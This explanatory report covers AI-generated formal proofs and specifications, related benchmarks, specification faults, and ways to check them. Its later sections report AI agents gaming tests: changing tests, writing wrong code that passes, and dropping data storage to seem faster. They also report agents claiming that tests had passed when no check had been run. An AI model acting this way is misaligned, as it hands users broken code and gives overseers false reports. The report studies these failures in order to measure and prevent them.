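The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each of 239 tests became a statement that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives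 their total length as about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, so some proofs apply to repaired code.

The statements apply to a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faults caused by several threads running at once, code loaded while the program runs, or hardware malfunctions. They also guarantee little about whether the results are right. `sort_readings` doesn't crash on lists of numbers, so a proof of this kind could succeed even if the function loses readings.

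In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project from November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved more specific properties. They verified security guarantees of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including authentication and the secrecy of past messages after a key leaks. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but a mistake in the specifications or descriptions could make them meaningless.

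The proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that older versions of Signal with known flaws failed verification. This shows that the specification is strong enough to rule out at least those flaws.

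### How often models can write code with proofs

*VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, tests how well models can write the specification, the code and the proof. The solutions are in the programming language Rust, and a tool called Verus checks the proofs. *VeriContest* (2026) gives these results for the strongest of ten models:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code from a description in plain language | 97.5% |
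| Formal specification | 57.2% |
| Proof | 13.8% |
| All of it, from the description alone | 6.8% |

The first three rates multiply to 7.7%, close to the measured rate for doing everything. Writing the code almost never caused a failure.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which attaches formal specifications and proofs to 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. When Claude Opus 4.8 received a correct specification, it produced a fix that passed the project's tests, matched a formally verified version and met the specification in 94% of cases, averaged over three verification systems. The two benchmarks are hard to compare directly because *SWE-Proof* supplies the specification, lets the agent run the verifier as it works, and allows proofs to assume that existing code behaves as described. Its fixes are also small, typically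 changing only two functions and 14 lines.

Some failures occur because a model writes a program before planning how to prove it correct. *P³* (2026) describes a method that plans the program and its proof together. Of the methods compared, it solved the most tasks with each of four models on three benchmarks, including *VERINA*.

### Proving the wrong property

A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification covers everything the user needs. If the manufacturer asked only for an ordered output, a model could give a valid proof that `sort_readings` meets the specification even if the function didn't do what the manufacturer needed.

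Ma and colleagues tested how well Opus 4.8 writes specifications given only the existing code and a description of the issue. Three model auditors searched each specification for faults, partly by running trial programs through the verifier. Only 56% of the specifications passed. The table shows four kinds of fault, with examples from the sorting task.

| Fault | Example | Specifications with this fault |
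|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code can meet the specification | it requires only an ordered output, so an empty list passes | 3.9% |
| Correct code cannot meet it | it requires each reading to be lower than the next, which rules out 60, 60 | 13.1% |
| It excludes valid inputs | it assumes that no reading repeats, so `sort_readings` passes | 3.1% |
| It leaves out part of the task | it covers the sorting but not the code that loads the readings | 42.5% |

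The specifications were therefore mostly correct for the functions they covered, but they covered too few functions. The auditors were language models, so these rates are estimates.

Errors in a specification's assumptions can be small and easy to overlook. In an example from *VERINA* (2025) involving a number k and a list of values, the model's specification required k to be less than the number of distinct values, which wrongly excluded the case where the two are equal.

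The compression program lean-zip has a proof that decompressing its output always returns the original, for any data and any compression setting (Lorica, 2026, *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*). But kirancodes, in *log who watches the watchers*, describes a crash in a part of the program that the proofs didn't cover. The proven property also doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it.

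A model's own specification may not help it write better code. Without a specification, Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues in *SWE-Proof*. When it wrote its own, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification system. With a correct specification, it resolved 95.1%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%.

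A model that misunderstands an issue will probably repeat the misunderstanding in both the specification and the code. Existing code can also mislead it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a plain-language requirement and a program that violated it, and the models sometimes wrote specifications that accepted the program. Among these specifications from GPT-5.4-mini in two groups of tasks, 38 followed the program's faulty behaviour, and 25 were just too weak to exclude it. This is a reason to write the specification before the code, or to have a model write it without seeing the code.

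*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that a more complete specification may require a harder proof. Training that rewards only accepted proofs could therefore favour weak specifications, much as rewarding format alone can favour empty answers.

### Testing the specification itself

The best way to find these faults is to test the specification itself. When Ma and colleagues built their benchmark, they required the verifier to accept a correct fix and reject the original faulty code. They then made small changes to the correct fix, one at a time, and required the verifier to reject most of the altered versions. Model auditors also tried to write incorrect code that met the specification, and to find inputs for which the specification did not match the real software's behavior.

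For the sorting function, the manufacturer could submit three programs to the verifier: a correct sort, `sort_readings` and a function that always returns an empty list. A specification that requires only that the output be in order would accept all three, which shows that it is missing a requirement. A specification that requires each reading to be lower than the next would reject the correct sort, because two readings can be equal.

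These tests need examples of right and wrong behaviour, which may not exist for a new program. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need such examples. A model writes the specification separately in two formal languages, and software accepts it only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. The languages express ideas differently, so the same mistake is less likely to appear in both. However, if the model misread "sort the readings" as including the removal of repeated values, both versions could include that error and still be proved equivalent.

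*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a simpler check for the language Dafny that detects some proofs that establish nothing. The check requires the code's stated guarantee to refer to at least one definition in a separate specification. This catches code with no real guarantee but misses definitions that are always true, so someone still has to read the definitions.

Specifications can be useful even without a proof, because software can turn them into checks that run with the program. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

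### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests are still the only check on most generated code, and a model can pass them in ways the user never wanted. Lorica reports that a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the code still passed the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models prioritize passing tests over doing the stated task. The researchers altered tests in two coding benchmarks so that no correct program could pass. In the prompts, they told models to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass meant that the model had broken these instructions, either by changing the tests or by writing incorrect code to pass them.

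When one test had a wrong expected result, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. The next table shows how the share of improper passes changed with the set-up in another version, where two tests contradict each other.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
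| Option to stop and ask for a person, real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced improper passes to almost zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting models retry after seeing failed tests raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the rate of improper passes from 33% to 38%.

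These models date from 2025, and the tasks were impossible by design, so the rates don't show how often ordinary code passes for the wrong reasons. The newer *SWE-Proof* comes closer to measuring that. Opus 4.8's fixes passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of issues. A model auditor then looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the project's own, and only 58.2% of issues still counted as solved. The difference of 26.8 points is about 32% of the passing fixes. The paper describes the 26.8 points as a share of the passing fixes, but it is a share of all issues.

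That figure may overstate how many fixes are bad, because the project's own fix is only one way to resolve an issue, and some differences may involve inputs that the issue didn't cover. A difference also doesn't suggest that the model was exploiting the tests, since an honest mistake could produce the same result.

A precise description in ordinary language helped considerably. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification in structured English, 80.0% of issues passed both the tests and the audit. Formal specifications did better, at 94%, but their final check was a proof against the specification instead of a search for differences from the project's fix. That difference may explain some of the gap.

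### Project rules that tests do not cover

Tests and proofs of behaviour usually don't check how the code is written. In StyleMBPP, for example, models kept passing functional tests while breaking more and more style rules. Software projects now put many such rules in plain-text files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of each session.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 98.2% of open-source projects with coding agent configuration files include at least one rule in them. About half have a rule on checking work before declaring it finished, and nearly as many have one on writing tests. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that the files have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed them, so a missed rule can go unnoticed.

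*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Some reported that all tests had passed when they had not run a matching check. The paper also cites an experiment by McMillan with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which the structure of the rules file had no detectable effect on compliance. Compliance seemed to fall as an agent wrote more functions in a session, but McMillan treats that result as exploratory.

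Following a rule can also lead to failing tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the rules file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Turning the rules into programs works better than relying on the file. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, which converts the rules into checks that run outside the model, and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The manufacturer could do this with ordinary tools. A formatter can enforce line length, file permissions can protect a folder, and a script can run the tests itself and reject work that fails. A rule such as "choose clear names" still needs a model or a person to judge the code.
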